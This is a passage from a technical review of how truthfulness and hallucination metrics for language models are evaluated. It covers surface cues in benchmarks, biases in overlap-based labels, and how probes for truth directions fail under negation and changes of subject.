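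That figure is hard to interpret because many TruthfulQA answers are complete claims. A model can correctly label "Nothing happens to you if you smash a mirror" as true without being given the question. Some of the 83% may therefore come from knowledge of the facts, which the benchmark is supposed to test.

Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, avoided this ambiguity by using a classifier that can't represent facts. It receives six numbers computed from the wording of an answer:

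- whether it opens with a negation
- how many negations it contains
- how often it hedges
- how many words it has
- how long the words are on average
- what share of its words are distinct

The researchers fitted a weighted sum of these features to the 790 pairs in the binary version, testing only on pairs left out of the fitting. This classifier labelled 68.9% of answers correctly, with an AUROC of 0.715.

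Most of the signal comes from negation. According to the project page for *Judging by the Cover*, 25% of the true answers begin with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones. The word "nothing" appears in 61 true answers and no false ones. Without the two negation features, the AUROC falls to 0.592.

HaluEval QA, a benchmark of correct and hallucinated answers, has a much stronger cue. The same six features reach an AUROC of 0.973 there, mainly because the hallucinated answers average 11.2 words and the correct ones 2.3. A later benchmark, HaluBench, has the same problem because 10,000 of its 14,900 test examples come from HaluEval QA. On those examples, the features reach 0.971 without the question or the source text.

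### When a negative answer is the right one

Namjoo and colleagues caution that negation isn't simply a flaw in TruthfulQA's wording. Its questions are about misconceptions, and the right reply to a misconception is often "no" or "nothing". Rewriting every true answer as a positive statement would make many of them awkward, and the questions would still be about things that don't happen.

Negation is a reliable cue to truth only because of how the developers chose the questions. "No" is the right answer to "Does smashing a mirror bring bad luck?" but the wrong answer to "Does smoking cause lung cancer?" A metric that accepts negative answers would do well on the first kind of question and badly on the second, so negation only coincides with truth, even where it is the natural way to state it. Developers could weaken the cue and still keep the questions about superstitions by adding questions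 whose surprising answer is "yes", but someone would have to check that the new answers are true.

### Pruning a benchmark

Namjoo and colleagues instead delete pairs, so that every remaining label is one that already existed. Their algorithm, Audit-Prune, works as follows:

1. Compute the six features for every answer, put them on a common scale and fit the classifier.
2. For each pair, find the gap between the true and the false answer on each feature.
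3. Score the pair by how strongly its gaps reinforce the pattern across the whole dataset.
4. Remove the pair with the highest score, then refit the classifier and recompute the scores.
5. Repeat until the AUROC is at or below a chosen threshold.
6. Go back through the removed pairs and restore any whose return keeps the AUROC at or below the threshold, until no more can return.

The score in step 3 is

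b = Σ |β| × |g|

where g is the pair's gap on a feature, β is the classifier's weight for that feature, and the sum includes only features on which the gap points the same way as the dataset's average gap. Suppose true answers in the dataset tend to have more negations and more words, with weights of 0.8 and 0.2. If a pair's true answer is two standard deviations higher on negations but one lower on length, the pair scores 0.8 × 2 = 1.6. Its length gap adds nothing because it runs against the general pattern.

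With a threshold of 0.53, the algorithm keeps 476 of the 790 pairs. The six-feature classifier labels 52.2% of the remaining answers correctly, with an AUROC of 0.528, only just distinguishable from chance. Refitting matters, because a simpler version that ranked the pairs once and removed them in that order never got the AUROC below 0.583.

Pruning changes the mix of subjects. All 37 categories keep at least one pair, but only 6 of 22 pairs about superstitions and 6 of 21 about myths and fairytales remain, compared with 14 of 16 about misquotations. Superstitions are among the clearest examples of what TruthfulQA was built to test, but pruning removes most of them because the true answer is usually "nothing happens". The 476 remaining pairs are useful for checking whether a result depends on negation, but they are a weaker test of resistance to superstition.

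Low scores on six features also don't rule out other cues. Chandak and colleagues describe a similar repair of HellaSwag, a benchmark on which models choose the most plausible continuation of a text. Other researchers had extracted a subset, GoldenSwag, on which models did less well when prompted with the options alone. But GoldenSwag still contained cues that a stronger method could find. When Chandak and colleagues trained a classifier on the options, it reached 93% on GoldenSwag and 87% on the original.

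Chandak and colleagues prefer to remove the options and have a judge compare the model's own answer with the reference, as SimpleQA does. They measured how well several grading methods agreed with a rule-based check on a set of mathematics problems, using a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Multiple choice scored 0.26, while using a model with only 1.7 billion parameters to match answers to the reference scored 0.97. Removing the options stops a model from comparing their style, though the judge could have stylistic biases of its own.

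### Factual corrections and harmless edits

Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, looked for such biases in six metrics that compare a summary with its source. QuestEval generates and answers questions about the texts, and SummaC uses an entailment model. UniEval, AlignScore and MiniCheck are models trained for this kind of comparison. ChatGPT-DA prompts a general-purpose language model, here GPT-4o-mini, for a score.

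The researchers took summaries with known errors and versions that people had corrected with as few changes as possible. They also asked GPT-4 to paraphrase, simplify or reword summaries without changing the facts. Only ChatGPT-DA consistently scored the corrected versions higher while giving fairly stable scores when only the wording changed. QuestEval's scores did not meaningfully improve after a correction. SummaC, UniEval and AlignScore were especially sensitive to harmless edits, and some metrics' scores changed more after these edits than after real corrections.

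GPT-4 may have introduced a few errors when it reworded the summaries, in which case a lower score would be right. Another experiment avoids this problem by adding words with no factual content. Ramprasad and Wallace found word pairs that were unusually common in the highest-scoring summaries and built the phrase "the document discusses" from them. They also wrote a sentence asserting that the summary follows from the document.

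Appending either phrase raised the scores of SummaC, UniEval, AlignScore and MiniCheck by about 0.1 to 0.15, which is comparable to the gain from correcting an error. The phrases alone, with no summary, scored more than 0.2 higher than the original summaries. In one example, which the researchers picked for its large effect, AlignScore gave 0.33 to a sentence about the release date of the PlayStation 4. The score rose to 0.76 when they added a sentence saying that the summary agreed with the document.

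The gains were often larger than the score difference between summaries from large models, such as GPT-4, and those from much smaller ones. A developer comparing two models with one of these metrics could therefore mistake a stock phrase in one model's output for greater accuracy.

One could object that nobody designed the metrics for such odd inputs. Ramprasad and Wallace reply that developers present them as tools for arbitrary documents and summaries. The objection has some force for the phrases on their own, since an incomplete sentence isn't a summary, but less when a phrase follows an ordinary summary, because language models often add remarks of this kind.

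ChatGPT-DA barely responded to the phrases, but it sometimes gave higher scores to true summaries that the source didn't support. Ramprasad and Wallace gave it Wikipedia articles altered to contain false claims, and compared its scores for two summaries, one that matched the altered article and one that was true but no longer matched. It scored the unsupported summary higher in 3.1% of cases. When the article was accurate and the unsupported summary was false, it scored the unsupported one higher in only 0.2%. Scoring a true but unsupported summary higher is an error for a metric of source support, although someone who wants a measure of truth might welcome it.

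### Word overlap and answer length

Surface cues also affect the word-overlap labels that researchers use to test hallucination detectors. The overlap measure is often ROUGE-L, with 0.3 as the threshold for a correct answer. For an answer of n words and a reference of k words, with L words in their longest shared sequence:

ROUGE-L = 2L / (k + n)

If the reference answer is "Paris hosted the 2024 Games", the false answer "Rome hosted the 2024 Games" shares four words with it in the same order and scores 0.8 (8/10). The true answer "The 2024 Games took place in Paris" shares only "the 2024 Games" in the same order and scores 0.5 (6/12). The measure ranks the false answer above the true one, and both pass a threshold of 0.3.

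The formula also penalises length. L can't exceed k, so the highest possible score is 2k / (k + n). If the reference is the single word "Paris", an answer of six words can score at most 2/7, or 0.29. "The Games took place in Paris" therefore counts as a hallucination, as does any other answer of six or more words.

In *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), three people checked 200 answers to questions from Google searches. Of the answers that the ROUGE-L rule marked as hallucinations, only 40% were wrong according to the human labels, compared with 74% of those a judge model marked. The sample deliberately included many answers on which the two methods disagreed, so these figures probably overstate how often each is wrong on ordinary answers.

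Detectors scored much higher with the overlap labels than with the judge's. Perplexity, for example, is low when a model assigned high probabilities to the words of its own answer. As a detector for Mistral 7B on the Google questions, it had an AUROC of 0.852 with ROUGE-L labels and 0.584 with the judge's. The paper reports this as a drop of 45.9%, which is relative to the lower figure. Relative to the higher one, the drop is 31%. Semantic entropy was more stable. Its average AUROC for Mistral over three datasets fell from 0.782 to 0.712.

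Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, explain why the labels can favour some detectors over others. If labelling errors are independent of a detector's scores, they pull its AUROC towards 0.5 without systematically favouring any method. If the errors and the scores both depend on something else, such as length, the errors can make the detector look better or worse than it is.

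Some detectors depend on answer length by construction. The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so it shrinks as the answer grows. With a probability of 0.9 for each token, a five-token answer has a probability of 0.59 and a twenty-token answer 0.12. A detector that treats improbable answers as doubtful will flag the longer one, and ROUGE-L labeling will often mark it as a hallucination, also because of its length, so the two agree even if the answer is true.

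Santilli and colleagues tested eight detection methods on four models and four datasets. Counting the words or characters in an answer was competitive with the detectors when labels were based on word overlap or similarity of representations, but ranked last when a judge assigned the labels.

*The Illusion of Progress* reports better results for length, even with a judge's labels. For Mistral, the average length of ten sampled answers had an AUROC of 0.713, close to semantic entropy's 0.732 and above perplexity's 0.635. Part of the disagreement comes from using ten samples, whose lengths also reflect how a model responds to the question. The length of a single answer did worse. For Llama 3.1 8B it reached 0.671, below every detector in the comparison, which fits the findings of Santilli and colleagues. For Mistral it still beat perplexity, at 0.693, so the choice of model matters too.

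An answer's length may be a real clue to whether it is true. A model that lacks the answer may add background and qualifications, and one error can lead to others as it elaborates. But the direction of the relationship differs between benchmarks. False answers are longer in HaluEval QA, while true answers tend to be slightly longer in TruthfulQA, so a detector that relied on length would need opposite rules for the two.

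A metric that is unaffected by one surface cue can still be affected by another. In tests by Santilli and colleagues, AlignScore's scores for short answers didn't depend on length and agreed well with human labels, but Ramprasad and Wallace raised its scores by adding a phrase.

### Whether a metric uses the cue

The six-feature classifier shows that someone could do well on TruthfulQA by attending to negation, but not that any particular model or metric does so. Chandak and colleagues give the same caveat about their 83% figure, since a model that sees the question may not need a shortcut.

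TruthfulQA's developers looked for signs that models had used the cues in the original version. They reasoned that if the extra options had helped, capable models should have done better with five or six options than with two. Nearly all did better with two, so they concluded that models had not exploited the options to a significant extent.

This evidence is weaker than it looks, because guessing is also easier with two options. Suppose a model knows the answers to 60% of the questions. With two options, it guesses half of the rest correctly and reaches 80%. With five options and no heuristic, it guesses a fifth of the rest correctly and reaches 68%. If a heuristic lets it solve a quarter of the questions it doesn't know, and it guesses on the others, it reaches 76% with five options. The heuristic adds eight points, but the model still does better with two options.

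The pruned benchmark provides another indirect check. Namjoo and colleagues ranked 14 open models on all 790 pairs and on the 476 left after pruning, and the two rankings correlated at 0.915. For random subsets of 476 pairs, the average correlation was 0.961, and 8% of the subsets fell below 0.915. If some models had depended on the six cues far more than others, the ranking would probably have changed more. This comparison would not detect a cue that helped all the models equally.

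A more direct method is to make the cue and the truth conflict. Suppose a metric follows a cue on a share w of answer pairs, and on the others chooses the true answer with probability a. Then:

- accuracy where the cue points to the true answer = w + (1 − w)a
- accuracy where the cue points to the false answer = (1 − w)a

The difference in accuracy between the two kinds of pair is w, the share of pairs on which the metric follows the cue. If the two sets are otherwise equally difficult, a metric with 90% accuracy on the first kind and 60% on the second follows the cue on about 30% of pairs.

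Namjoo and colleagues built a set of 131 pairs of true and false answers about misconceptions. The false answers are longer and hedged, and they open with a negation, while the true answers are short positive statements. The researchers then used TruthfulQA answers to train classifiers, essentially probes, on the internal representations of nine language models. The classifier for Llama-3.2-3B chose the true answer in only 26.7% of the new pairs.

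Difficult questions alone would push accuracy towards 50%, so a result far below that means that some feature of the false answers led the classifier to choose them. Training on the 476 pruned pairs raised its accuracy to 45.0%, whereas random subsets of the same size left it at about 24%, so cues in the training data caused much of the problem. Pruning significantly raised accuracy for five of the nine classifiers, but it made no significant difference for any of them on 131 ordinary factual questions with unmanipulated wording.

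These results show that probes can pick up surface cues from TruthfulQA, to an extent that varies between models. Because the researchers tested classifiers they had trained on the answers, the results don't show that a language model relies on the same cues when it answers the questions itself.

A metric that ignores wording may still track common opinion rather than truth. If someone changes "Paris" to "Rome" in a claim about the 2024 Games, a measure of opinion will lower its score just as a measure of truth would. Their scores may differ when the edit replaces "Smashing a mirror has no effect on your luck" with "Smashing a mirror brings bad luck", which introduces an error but may bring the claim closer to what people believe. An edit test should therefore include popular errors as well as obvious ones.

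## Consistency under negation, rephrasing and change of subject

A metric's verdicts should stay consistent when someone negates a claim, rewords it or changes the subject. Most research on these changes concerns probes. If a probe fails after such a change, it may be tracking only a feature of the claims that researchers used to fit it.

### Requirements for belief and for truth

Herrmann and Levinstein wrote their four requirements to decide when a pattern in a model's activations is like a belief:

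- Accuracy: the verdicts that a probe reads from the pattern are mostly right on subjects where the model should have true beliefs.
- Coherence: the verdicts obey logic and probability, extend to combined claims, and stay the same when someone rewords a claim.
- Uniformity: the same pattern, read in the same way, works across subjects.
- Use: the model relies on the pattern when it produces text.

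A pattern can meet each requirement to varying degrees. Accuracy is a requirement because true beliefs should help to explain why a model performs well. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring only reasonable beliefs, since a model trained on misleading text could reasonably believe falsehoods. They decided against this partly because it is hard to work out which falsehoods a model should believe after training on most of the good text on the internet.

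Beliefs can be false, so a measure of truth needs a different list:

| Requirement | For a belief | For a measure of truth |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | On subjects where the model should have true beliefs | On every kind of claim that people will score |
| Coherence | Yes | Yes |
| Uniformity | One pattern across subjects | Correct scores across subjects, by any method |
| Use | The model relies on the pattern | Not required |

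Coherence carries over almost unchanged, because the logical conditions on a score already include most of it. Uniformity carries over only in part, because a measure of truth has to be correct across subjects but can use a different method for each. For example, it could check museum hours on the web and multiplication with a calculator.

The requirement of use doesn't carry over to truthfulness metrics. A search pipeline can score a model's claims correctly even though the model never receives the scores. A probe can also meet the requirement and still score a false claim as true, for example by correctly detecting that a model relies on the superstition that breaking a mirror brings bad luck when it answers questions.

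### Negated claims

In *Still no lie detector for language models* (2025), Herrmann and Levinstein tested Azaria and Mitchell's probes and found that they failed on negation. Adding negated claims to a set of common facts reduced accuracy from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, depending on the layer and the training method. Herrmann and Levinstein add that the probes failed even after some training on other negated sentences.

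A probe with accuracy near 50% may be guessing, or it may be right about affirmative claims and systematically wrong about negated ones. For example, a probe that correctly labels 80% of affirmative claims and 20% of negated ones has 50% accuracy on an equal mix of the two.

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, found a systematic error. They fitted a probe at each of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using claims such as "The city of Paris is in France", and tested the probes on negated versions. From layer 4 onwards, the probes were almost perfect on new affirmative claims. But on negated claims, the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC of about 0, meaning that nearly every false claim scored above nearly every true one. Probes from the middle layers ranked both affirmative and negated claims correctly.

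An AUROC of 0 requires as much information as an AUROC of 1, because reversing the scores would make the ranking perfect. The early probes must therefore track something closely connected with the facts, but not truth itself, since a score that tracked truth wouldn't reverse when someone adds "not". They could be tracking whether the city and the country belong together, which coincides with truth in affirmative claims and with falsehood in negated ones.

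A simple formula shows how the reversal could happen and then disappear in later layers. Let t be 1 for a true claim and −1 for a false one, and let n be 1 for an affirmative claim and −1 for a negated one. The product tn is then 1 when the city and country match and −1 when they don't. Suppose a probe's score is

s = gt + qtn

where g is the weight on truth and q the weight on the match. With g = 1 and q = 3, the scores are:

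| Claim | True? | Do city and country match? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France. | Yes | Yes | 4 |
| Paris is in Australia. | No | No | −4 |
| Paris is not in Australia. | Yes | No | −2 |
| Paris is not in France. | No | Yes | 2 |

The probe ranks affirmative claims correctly and negated claims in reverse. If g were larger than q, it would rank both correctly.

Measurements by Poulis and colleagues fit this account. At layer 7, a direction whose relation to truth reverses under negation explained about 38% of the truth-related variation in activations, while a general direction, which follows truth in both affirmative and negated sentences, explained about 10%. At layer 12 each explained about 33%, and in the middle layers the general direction dominated. Poulis and colleagues describe the early probes as capturing sentence polarity (whether a sentence is affirmative or negated).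 But polarity alone wouldn't produce the reversal, because a probe that responded only to the word "not" would give all negated claims similar scores, for an AUROC of about 0.5.

Alternatively, the early layers may represent truth, but with opposite signs in affirmative and negated sentences. That would matter to someone studying how the model works, but not to someone using the probe as a metric, because its scores are wrong whenever a claim contains a negation.

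Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, attribute failures on negation mainly to the model rather than the probe. They trained four types of probe on affirmative claims about six topics, such as animals and inventors, and tested them on negated claims about the same facts. The probes succeeded on none of the topics with Llama-2-7B, on four with Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, on five with Llama-3.1-70B, and on all six with the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-70B. A control experiment supports part of their view. When they replaced Llama-3.1-8B's weights with random ones, AUROC on claims about animals fell from 1.0 to between 0.50 and 0.58, so the probes had not created the pattern by themselves.

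The trend with capability is less secure. Bao and colleagues counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a success, which is a low standard. They also used only one layer per model, the one where true and false claims were furthest apart relative to the spread within each group. For Llama-3.1-8B this was layer 12, about where Poulis and colleagues found the two directions equally strong in the instruction-tuned version. The choice of layer may therefore explain some of the failures. The same could be true of Llama-2-7B, which Poulis and colleagues didn't test.

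*Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models' answers across multiple-choice questions did not become more consistent with size alone, but did with further training on code and mathematics. That training also made logical failures more common.

### Rewording and reordering prompts

A metric should give a claim and its paraphrase the same score. Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026), in *Rethinking Hallucinations*, measured a related property of models, which is whether a model picks the same answer to a question when the prompt around it changes. They define the self-consistency of a model on a question as the probability that two randomly chosen prompts lead to the same answer:

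SC = 1 − P(the two answers differ)

If nine of ten prompts lead to one answer and the tenth to another, SC = 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. A split of eight to two gives 0.68. Ganesh and colleagues treat a question as consistent if SC is at least 0.8. For a whole benchmark, they report ambiguity, the share of questions on which at least two prompts lead to different answers. Ambiguity is stricter, since a question on which nine of ten prompts agree still counts as ambiguous.

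Prompt multiplicity is their term for prompts that give a model different answers to individual questions, often with almost the same overall accuracy. They looked for it in 16 open models, and their main comparison gives results for the largest model in each of six families:

| Benchmark | What changed in the prompt | Ambiguity |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | The order of the example questions | 17–23% |
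| Wiki-FACTOR, on statements from Wikipedia | The wording, by automatic paraphrase | 37–47% |
| Med-HALT, on medical questions | The order of the answer options | 31–61% |

On TruthfulQA, Llama3-8B-Instruct's overall accuracy hardly varied across prompts, averaging 39.3% with a standard deviation of 0.75 points, yet its answer changed on 17.1% of the questions. Gains on some questions cancelled losses on others, so an evaluator who looked only at accuracy would have thought the model stable.

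Each of the three benchmarks had a different kind of change, so the percentages don't show that TruthfulQA is the most stable. Reordering the examples doesn't alter the question. Only the Wiki-FACTOR test involved rewording, and Ganesh and colleagues didn't check that the paraphrases kept the original meaning, so some of the changed answers may have been correct for the reworded question.

Most errors on TruthfulQA were consistent, which makes sense for a benchmark about misconceptions. On Med-HALT, far more answers varied with the prompt, as if the models were guessing.

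This difference affects metrics that use a model's uncertainty as a sign of error. Ganesh and colleagues tested four of them, including perplexity and a version of SelfCheckGPT, which compares repeated samples. For each model, they averaged each metric's scores separately for correct and incorrect answers, and for consistent and inconsistent ones. They then tested whether each pair of averages differed reliably across the 16 models. On TruthfulQA, all four metrics separated consistent from inconsistent answers (p-values of 0.025 or less), but none separated correct from incorrect answers at the 0.05 level (p = 0.899 for perplexity).

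Ganesh and colleagues conclude that such methods detect consistency rather than correctness. Their results support this most clearly on TruthfulQA. On each of the other two benchmarks, three of the four metrics also separated correct from incorrect answers. Consistency is probably a fair guide to correctness where models mostly guess, but a poor one where they repeat misconceptions.

Search can add inconsistency. When Ganesh and colleagues gave models passages from Wikipedia, accuracy improved, but the search often returned different passages for paraphrases of the same question, which led to different answers. A metric that searches for evidence could have the same problem. An evaluator could measure this by submitting several paraphrases of each claim and computing SC for the verdicts.

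Probes are sensitive to the prompt as well. Poulis and colleagues compared probes fitted to bare claims with probes fitted to the same claims preceded by the question "Is the following correct?". A probe's weights define a direction in the space of activations, often called a truth direction. For simple facts about cities, the two directions were almost at right angles (a cosine similarity near 0) in some layers, and probes fitted to bare claims did much worse in certain layers when the question was added. The question contains no information about the cities, so a measure of truth shouldn't respond to it.

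### Claims that a model has no information about

A probe with only two verdicts has to label a claim true or false even if the model's training text contained nothing about its subject. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, add a third verdict, "neither". A claim counts as true for the model if the model's support for it reaches a threshold, false if the support for its negation does, and neither if both fall short.

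The third verdict, "neither", describes the model's knowledge rather than the world. "The city of Bissau is in Congo" is false, but if a model's training text never mentioned Bissau, a measure of the model's belief should return "neither". A measure of truth should still reject the claim, or return no verdict if it lacks the evidence.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad criticise three assumptions behind earlier probes:

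- Truth and falsehood are opposite ends of one axis. This leaves no separate place for claims the model knows nothing about.
- The labels in a dataset match what the model has learned. They may not, as with Bissau. Raw probe scores also aren't reliable probabilities, so 0.5 could mean that the model is uncertain or that the probe works badly.
- The last token carries the verdict. In "The city of Riga is in Latvia." most probes read the activations at the full stop, although the claim becomes true or false at "Latvia".

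Their own probe, sAwMIL, reads every token and selects the informative ones. It combines three classifiers, each of which separates one kind of claim (true, false or "neither") from the rest. It also uses conformal prediction, which returns a set of labels with a chosen probability, such as 90%, of containing the right one. Its prediction counts as confident if the set contains a single label.

The researchers tested six methods on 16 open models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters. They built three datasets, on the locations of cities, the uses of medicines and the meanings of words, each with affirmative and negated claims. For the "neither" claims they invented names, as in "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". They judged the methods by five criteria:

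- Correlation: the probe labels new claims from its own dataset correctly.
- Generalization: it also works on the other datasets.
- Manipulation: shifting the model's activations along the probe's direction changes the model's output.
- Locality: the shift mainly affects the words that make the claim true or false.
- Selectivity: in research on probes, this usually means doing much better with real labels than with arbitrary ones.

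Two-way probes did moderately well on their own datasets when they read the last token, and worse on new datasets or when they read whole sentences. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad added conformal prediction to these probes, so that a claim counted as "neither" unless exactly one label remained in the prediction set. The probes still confidently marked many claims about invented places as true or false. Asking the models directly did not solve the problem, because they tended to overuse one answer, as Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct did with "false". sAwMIL did well in both settings and transferred best between datasets.

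Part of its advantage comes from the comparison's design, because the two-way probes were never trained on "neither" claims. The invented names could also act as a surface cue. A classifier could label a claim "neither" because "Staakess" is an unfamiliar string, without responding to the model's lack of support for the claim. Claims about real but obscure towns would be a harder test. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad acknowledge that their "neither" claims need further validation.

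They also conclude that models don't represent truth and falsehood as opposites, because the directions for "true" and "false" had a cosine similarity well above −1. That doesn't follow from the similarity alone. Suppose a model's activations have just two dimensions, one for truth and one for familiarity, with true claims at (1, 1), false claims at (−1, 1) and unfamiliar claims at (0, 0). Truth and falsehood are exact opposites on the first dimension. But a classifier that separates true claims from all others can use the direction (1, 1), and one that separates false claims from all others can use (−1, 1). These directions have a cosine similarity of 0, because both classifiers must exclude the unfamiliar claims.

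The test of manipulation and locality comes closest to the requirement of use. The researchers cut each claim short, as in "The city of Riga is in", and shifted the activations along a probe's direction, once forwards and once backwards. They recorded how the log-probability of the correct ending changed, compared with that of a random ending of the same length:

effect = (change for the correct ending, forwards − backwards) − (change for the random ending, forwards − backwards)

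If the correct ending gains 0.5 forwards and loses 0.4 backwards, while the random ending gains 0.2 and loses 0.1, the effect is (0.5 + 0.4) − (0.2 + 0.1) = 0.6. Subtracting the random ending's total removes any change that affects all words alike.

The average effect, divided by the variation left over in the data, was 0.439 for sAwMIL and 0.155 for the simplest two-way probe. TTPD, a two-way probe designed to handle negation, reached 0.411, although it classified claims less well than sAwMIL and transferred poorly. A direction can therefore influence what a model writes without being a good measure of truth. These averages use absolute values, so they measure how strongly a direction affects the correct ending but not whether shifting towards "true" makes that ending more likely.

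### Probes on new subjects

The three datasets of Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad contain short claims about how two things are related. Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) tested larger changes of subject in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*. They had models answer questions from seven datasets, covering general knowledge, reading comprehension, biology and arithmetic, and a judge labelled the answers. They then fitted a probe for each dataset to predict whether the model's answer was correct.

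Probes transferred well between some sets of general-knowledge questions, but poorly between these and biology or mathematics. Most pairs of directions had a cosine similarity below 0.5, which Azizian and colleagues describe as near-orthogonal. That is a loose use of the term, because a cosine of 0.5 is an angle of 60 degrees. The main model's activations have 3,584 dimensions, where two random directions would usually have a cosine within about 0.03 of zero. Two directions with a cosine of 0.4 are far from identical, but the similarity probably reflects something the two tasks share.

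Pairs with more similar directions also tended to transfer better (correlation 0.59). Similarity therefore accounts for about 35% of the variation in transfer, and other differences between the tasks account for the rest.

Poor transfer matters in practice because a user rarely knows in advance what subject a question will cover. Azizian and colleagues fitted probes to six tasks, tested them on the seventh, and aimed for a false acceptance rate of at most 30%. With the standard cutoff, the average rate was 34%, but in a fifth of the cases it was about 69% or higher. Their most cautious method for setting the cutoff lowered the average to 9%, but it accepted only 24% of the correct answers.

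Bao and colleagues report much better transfer. They fitted probes to simple claims on six topics and applied them to Llama-3.1-8B on questions from TriviaQA and from MMLU, which covers 57 academic and professional subjects. All four types of probe ranked correct answers above incorrect ones more often than chance. On MMLU they generally did better than probes fitted to MMLU itself.

The best probe was less impressive as a filter. Of the model's TriviaQA answers, 55.3% were correct. The probe accepted 80.3% of the answers, and 64.1% of those were correct, so it accepted about 93% of the correct answers and about 65% of the incorrect ones. A probe can therefore transfer better than chance and still accept a larger share of incorrect answers than most users would tolerate.

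In *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) applied all four of Herrmann and Levinstein's requirements to probes on layers and on attention heads, which are smaller components within a layer. They found that the probes were highly accurate in large models and moderately coherent, and that shifting activations along a probe's direction reliably changed behaviour. Training on diverse data also gave truth directions that were consistent across domains, which seems to contradict the results of Azizian and colleagues.

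These studies differ in several ways that could explain the conflict:

| | Azizian and colleagues | Bao and colleagues | Poulis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models in the transfer tests | Three, including Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Llama-3.1-8B | Mainly Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
| Layers | The last, and one at 75% depth | Layer 12 of 32 | All |
| What the probe judges | The model's own answers | Answers from a dataset, and the model's own | Claims and equations from a dataset |
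| Standard of success | A probe fitted to the same task | Chance | Both |

Model capability explains little of the difference between Azizian's and Bao's conclusions, since both used versions of the same model. Bao and colleagues present evidence that more capable models do better on negation within a topic, but they didn't compare models on transfer to new subjects.

The choice of layer explains some of the results but not all of them. Poulis and colleagues found that probes for city facts worked from early layers, while probes for arithmetic worked only from much later ones, so a study at one layer can miss a pattern that exists at another. Probes can still transfer between subjects at late layers. At layer 25, a probe fitted to equations with one operation, such as 37 + 15 = 52, reached an average AUROC of 0.96 on simple claims about cities.

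The kind of task appears to matter more. Poulis and colleagues also used claims that require counting, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities. A probe fitted to these claims reached an AUROC of 0.82 on new ones, while a probe fitted to the same kind of claim with only two cities, which a model can check without counting, reached 0.57. Both kinds of claim were about geography and the model had the same facts available, so counting was probably responsible for the difference, though longer sentences may have contributed. General knowledge, biology and arithmetic differ at least as much in the steps they require.

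Diverse training data seems to help, but how much is unclear. Poulis and colleagues cite work from 2024 in which training on more than 40 datasets improved transfer. In Azizian and colleagues' study, a probe trained on six tasks did worse on the seventh than a probe trained on the seventh itself, and a more complex probe with 16 components did not close the gap. Six tasks may be too few, or the domains in Mendozza and Søgaard's study may have been more alike than biology and arithmetic are.

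Some of the conflict arises only because the studies define success differently. If a probe reaches an AUROC of 0.70 on a new task where a task-specific probe reaches 0.90, it has transferred by the standard of Bao and colleagues but largely failed by that of Azizian and colleagues. On all this evidence, truth directions probably carry over between tasks that depend on recalling similar facts, and much less to tasks that require calculation or specialised knowledge. A developer who wants to use a probe as a metric should therefore test it separately on each kind of task.

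### Consistent errors

Even if later research finds a probe that handles negation, paraphrase and every change of subject, its consistency won't establish that it measures truth, because a metric that tracks what is true in a fairy tale can be just as consistent. A method that Burns and colleagues introduced in 2022 shows the difficulty, because it uses consistency to look for belief. Roughly, it searches, without using labels, for a probe whose probabilities for a claim and its negation add up to 1. Herrmann and Levinstein argue that too many properties satisfy such a condition, including being true in some other possible world and being believed by most Westerners.

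Adding the other three requirements doesn't exclude common opinion either. Opinion is accurate on the settled claims that evaluators can label. It is roughly coherent, since people who believe a claim usually reject its negation, whatever the wording. It covers geography, medicine and superstition alike. Using it would also help a language model predict text, because what people generally believe affects what they write. Bao and colleagues accept that their probes probably capture an overlap between widely held beliefs and objective facts.

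## Agreement between independent measures

An evaluator who wants to check a truthfulness metric against truth needs another way to find out what is true. A second metric would also need checking, and human readers and answer keys can be wrong too. The evaluator can check some claims directly against the facts, such as a museum's opening hours, but this is slow, and for many claims it is impossible. Evaluators therefore often compare fallible measures with each other.

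### Thermometers without a standard

In *Inventing Temperature* (2004), the historian and philosopher of science Hasok Chang describes the same problem in the early study of heat. A liquid thermometer relies on the assumption that its liquid expands by the same amount with each degree. Testing this for mercury means measuring its expansion at known temperatures, which requires a thermometer already known to be correct. Thermometers with different liquids disagree even if they all read 0 in melting ice and 100 in boiling water. When mercury reads 50, alcohol reads about 44 and water about 26.

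People first trusted thermometers because they rose when things felt warmer, and later used them to correct the sense of touch. In the 1840s the physicist Victor Regnault applied a test that needed no prior standard. If a type of thermometer shows the true temperature, all thermometers of that type should give the same reading in the same conditions. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass differed by several degrees at high temperatures. Air thermometers filled to different densities agreed closely, so Regnault preferred them.

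His test could rule out a type of thermometer but couldn't prove one correct, since all air thermometers might share an error. Likewise, if two metrics give opposite verdicts on a claim, one must be wrong, but they can also agree and both be wrong.

Agreement between metrics is also weaker evidence than agreement between Regnault's air thermometers. Regnault deliberately varied a condition that could have caused errors, whereas metrics often share sources of error. Judge models are trained on much of the same text, search-based metrics often retrieve the same pages, and VeriFastScore was trained on VeriScore's verdicts.

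Suppose each of two metrics is wrong about 10% of claims. In one case their errors are independent. In the other, a set of shared misconceptions makes both wrong about the same 8% of claims, and the rest of their errors are independent:

| | Claims on which they agree | Share of those on which both are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 82% | 1.2% |
| Mostly shared errors | 96% | 8.4% |

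Metrics that share errors agree more often than metrics with independent errors, but their agreement is much weaker evidence that their verdicts are correct. An evaluator who saw only the agreement rates would put more trust in the metrics that share errors.

### Convergent and discriminant validity

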